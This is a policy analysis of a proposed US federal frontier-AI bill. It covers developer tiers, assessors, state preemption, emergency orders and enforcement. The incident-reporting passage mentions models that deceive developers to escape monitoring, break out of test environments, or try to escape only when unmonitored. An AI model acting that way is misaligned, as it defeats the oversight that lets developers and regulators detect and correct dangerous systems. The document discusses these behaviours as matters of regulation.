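The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to Daniel Parshall's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026). Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, had complained that under the earlier draft a laboratory well funded by investors but without revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations. The new bottom tier has no revenue test, but the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory without revenue would stay at the bottom however much it spent. It would have to report only incidents until it released a model, when it would also have to file a model report.

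The safety frameworks would cover mostly the same topics as the ones California already requires. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days. The penalties would also be heavier, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would apply the earlier draft's test of whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended fixes, and the assessor would then have a week to say whether it considered the response adequate.

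Companies would choose their own assessors, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. The assessor could keep its license if it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

The bill still does not clearly require a company to carry out an assessor's recommendations, a weakness Bullock had criticized in the earlier draft. The Under Secretary might be able to fix this, because the licensing rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. The bill also does not require anyone to approve a model before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this leaves the decision to companies with a strong incentive to release risky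 systems.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both count, even if nobody was hurt. The bill also restores a category missing from the earlier draft, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Parshall reads "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, but the bill does not define the term. He also warns that a fall in reported escapes could mean either that models had stopped trying to escape or that they had learned to try only when unmonitored.

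### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 lists the three subjects on which states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. Because the list is organized by subject, courts would mostly not have to decide whether a law regulated development or deployment, the question that made the earlier draft hard to apply. For example, a report published at a model's release would be a federal matter because it discloses catastrophic risks, whether it belonged to development or deployment.

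| What states could no longer require | Federal duty in its place | When the federal duty would start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | For large developers | One year after enactment |
| Risk reports with new models | For all frontier developers | At enactment |
| Outside audits | Yearly audit for large developers | One year after enactment |
| Outside judgments of whether precautions are adequate | For very large developers | Up to a year after Commerce licenses an assessor able to take on the work |
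| Incident reports | For all frontier developers | Once Commerce sets up a reporting system, due within 180 days |

States would keep much more than under the earlier draft. California's law on training data, AB 2013, would probably survive because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive too, since they are not among the three subjects. That matters because the FRONTIER Act has none of its own.

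The savings clause also addresses the objections of child-safety groups that opposed the draft. States could still pass AI laws specifically to protect minors, including rules on age checks, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm. They could also set conditions for the AI systems that state agencies buy. Generally applicable laws would survive if they "do not target artificial intelligence developers". LawAI expects that a court would not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies.

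### What "new" means

The meaning of "new" could determine whether the bill displaces any existing law. California, New York and Illinois have already passed their frontier laws. If an obligation is new only when a state creates it after the federal act, all three laws would stay in force, and Section 9 would only stop other states from copying them.

The sponsors, however, aimed the clause at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. A court could reach that result by reading "new" to mean additional to what federal law requires. But an Illinois rule that merely repeated a federal one would then not be "new", and Illinois might be free to keep enforcing its copy with its own penalties.

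A court would probably still find that Section 9 displaces the existing laws. It bars states from enforcing obligations as well as adopting them, and a reading that spared the three frontier laws would defeat most of the section's purpose. But as *Lindeen* showed in securities law, judges may give little weight to a legislative explanation that Congress left out of the text. Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new" or naming a date.

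### The proviso on deployment rules

States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, including through consumer-protection and civil rights laws, "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" concerning the development, training, evaluation or release of models. This proviso is broader than the ban it qualifies because it is not limited to catastrophic risk and omits the word "new."

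Suppose a state requires companies that train hiring models to test them for racial bias. The proviso would take that law outside the savings clause for deployment rules, but that alone would not preempt it. Section 9's ban covers only the three listed subjects, and bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. On a straightforward reading, the state law would survive.

A company would argue that the proviso shows Congress wanted states to stay out of model development. It could then ask a court to strike down the hiring law as an obstacle to that policy, just as the Supreme Court rejected the airbag claim in *Geier*. This argument is weaker than the plain reading, because Congress would have had no reason to list three subjects if it meant to cover the whole field. But it could still support years of litigation. A clause confirming that the proviso preempts nothing by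 itself would remove the argument.

Florida's suit against OpenAI would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the state's consumer law binds every business. But Section 9 also covers an "order, or other requirement", and Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. OpenAI could argue that such an order targets an AI developer and imposes outside verification, which only Washington could require under the Act. If the court agreed, Florida could still win penalties and an end to false advertising, but it would lose its most far-reaching remedy.

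### Where the match fails

As in the earlier draft, the ban on state laws would take effect a year before large developers had to publish frameworks and hire auditors. ARI expects the market for licensed assessors to take years to develop. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The sponsors could make that change and still keep the goal of one national standard.

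Some companies would be freed from a state duty without becoming subject to the federal one. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $700 million in AI spending over three years would meet California's $500 million revenue test but not the federal spending test. Section 9 would stop California from requiring the framework, because the ban applies regardless of how much a developer spends. The federal test would also cover some companies that spend heavily on AI but have too little revenue to meet California's test.

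The Under Secretary could widen this gap by regulation. The bill would let the official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, with a review at least every two years. Raising the revenue or spending threshold would free companies from federal duties without returning any power to the states. As with the SEC's definition of a qualified purchaser, a federal agency could change who escapes review without a new vote in Congress.

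Thresholds may need to rise because computing gets cheaper, and a fixed limit can eventually cover companies whose models are no longer unusual or dangerous. But developers also learn to get more from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the limit. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models posing catastrophic risk, but does not allow the Under Secretary to lower them to do so. Parshall would reverse the rule so that the computing threshold could fall.

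Section 9's clause on incident reports also reaches beyond frontier models. It covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if the model is small and the danger is not catastrophic. A state might want the maker of a small medical model to report cases in which it gave patients harmful advice. Read literally, Section 9 would bar the state from requiring those reports, and the bill would put no federal duty in their place. The clause's heading refers to "frontier AI", which supports a narrower reading, but adding that limit to the text would be safer. ARI has warned that the drafting could affect laws protecting patients and consumers.

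Finally, the ban would have no expiry date, whereas the one in the earlier draft would have lasted three years. Parshall points out that nothing ties it to the federal duties. If a court struck those duties down, the ban could remain in force. The danger is smaller if the court relies on the First Amendment, since the equivalent state disclosure rules would probably be invalid for the same reason. It is greater if the court finds a defect that affects only the federal system, such as how the Under Secretary is appointed. Adding a sentence that ends the ban whenever the matching federal duty ends would solve the problem.

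### State attorneys general under a federal standard

The bill keeps the earlier draft's shared enforcement system, in which state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and can sue under the federal rules. If a redaction in an assessor's report seemed too broad, Illinois's attorney general, for example, could also ask the Under Secretary to review it.

If Illinois concluded that a developer had hidden a theft of model weights, it could sue for the federal penalties and for an order requiring compliance. It would normally have to notify the federal Attorney General and the Under Secretary first. The federal Attorney General could join Illinois's case, or put it on hold by bringing a separate case over the same violations. If the federal case came first, Illinois could not sue that developer over those violations while the federal case was pending.

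Illinois could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one "without a binding resolution on the merits". A settlement might well count as a binding resolution, so a lenient federal settlement could end a stronger state case. The bill gives the state no right to take part in the federal case or object to the terms of a settlement. Spitzer faced no such limit in 2002, when New York and the SEC each acted against Merrill Lynch over the same research.

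The arrangement has advantages. A developer would face one set of rules and, in most cases, one government at a time. Federal officials could not block a state's lawsuit by declining to investigate, because only a federal lawsuit would stop it.

But opting in would not make violations easier to find. As Parshall notes, the bill contains no power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents after an incident. The assessors would have broad access to the largest developers and could refer violations to the attorneys general. For other developers, officials would depend mainly on what the company reported until a lawsuit allowed them to demand more. Spitzer, by contrast, could obtain Merrill's emails before he sued.

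### Emergency orders and the June withdrawal of Fable

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as public access. No state law provides a comparable power, so this part of the bill adds to existing rules instead of replacing them.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and lasting up to 45 days. The company would get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could also demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so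 willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A company could lose access to its most valuable product for more than a month before a judge considered whether the government had a good reason. The bill's defenders can answer that a court might move too slowly in a real emergency, and that the time limits are short.

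The Commerce Department's export-control order of June 12, 2026 showed what can happen without such a procedure. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over fears about the model's hacking abilities. Bullock objects that the government was caught by surprise, relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, though he takes no position on whether the order was wise.

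The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an action that did not follow Section 8. If the law had been in force when Commerce issued its June order, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

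It might still have lost, because the clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason. Commerce could have said it was keeping sensitive technology from foreign rivals, an ordinary purpose of export controls. A judge would then have had to decide, in a national security case, whether that was the real reason.

Section 8 might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner, either. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the model returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. A provisional order under Section 8 could have lasted more than twice as long. But Anthropic would have received a stated basis for the order, conditions for ending it and a hearing. Other developers would also have learned from these what the government considered too dangerous.

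The bill provides only a limited system for warning the Secretary that such an order may be needed. An assessor would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the few very large developers would have assessors. For other developers, the Under Secretary would review incident reports but would have no specific duty to pass on the worst ones. Parshall also points out that the bill does not explain how Commerce would coordinate with the agencies that investigate and defend against cyberattacks.

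### Whether Washington would have the capacity

Bullock supports federal authority largely because he thinks only the federal government has the expertise and legal powers to regulate AI seriously. He argues that such regulation may be needed within ten years, perhaps within two. Because an agency cannot build technical expertise in a few months, he wants Congress to start now, even if the first rules do little.

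He uses Illinois's audits to show what states lack. The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but gives no agency explicit power to define them. He thinks federal rules could prevent the leniency he expects from Illinois's auditors.

That argument supports the licensed assessors, whose methods and independence the Under Secretary would regulate, but it does not work as well for the yearly audits of large developers. The FRONTIER Act describes those audits in nearly the same general terms as Illinois's law and does not require the auditors to be licensed. A large developer below the top tier could therefore exchange a weak state audit for a similarly weak federal one.

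The bill also provides less money than the draft it came from. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. It would also have moved CAISI out of the Commerce Department's standards institute so that it could act more like a regulator. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to the new Under Secretary and, as Parshall notes, appropriates nothing. Large developers would pay registration fees, but the bill sets these to cover the cost of running the registration system, not of writing rules or supervising assessors.

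Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum standards for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for assessors, define which changes to models and frameworks trigger new disclosures, and open confidential channels for two kinds of report. The Under Secretary would then have to review every report a developer submitted. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, so a secretary who disliked the program could pick someone who also disliked it.

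New York's office has more secure funding because large developers must pay for it. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could in theory. He is probably right, but the department's greater potential matters little until Congress funds it. The 2012 transfer of investment advisers showed how much supervision depends on staffing.

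Writing an office into law would at least make it harder to abolish. Parshall gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks under an executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo during an investigation. The FRONTIER Act would prevent the Under Secretary's duties from being ended that way, but they could still go unfunded.

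### From a ceiling toward a floor

In July the sponsors still wanted a federal ceiling on state rules. In his announcement, Obernolte promised a "uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state rules. The bill went to two House committees on the day he introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. The Senate had its own draft by then, but the clearest signs of a change came from the House in November.

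On November 19, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would reportedly let states keep stronger rules, making the federal duties a minimum instead of a maximum.

The same day, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency power over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The three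 were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

A federal floor would remove most of the gaps in the July bill. California could enforce its framework requirement while Commerce wrote its rules. State law would still apply if a court struck down a federal duty or the Under Secretary raised a threshold too far, and nobody would need to litigate the meaning of "new".

This approach sacrifices uniformity, because a developer that met the federal standard might still face a different kind of audit in Illinois and further reports in New York. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the industry's campaign for a single rulebook as Congress weighed a federal floor. The industry had already lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut.

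The state laws already address part of this problem with provisions for accepting equivalent federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a developer would file a declaration choosing to follow the federal rule. Breaking that rule would then also violate state law.

Under a federal floor, Illinois could therefore sue under its own statute and might avoid the rule that makes state cases wait for federal ones. Companies would face fewer duplicate requirements but could still face more than one enforcer.

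The November elections favor the supporters of a floor. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will have less reason to accept a ceiling in exchange for federal safety rules. But they will still need President Trump's signature, and his administration has spent more than a year trying to limit state AI laws. Obernolte supported new federal duties in return for a uniform standard. If the revision gives up that standard, its supporters will need another way to win Republican votes.
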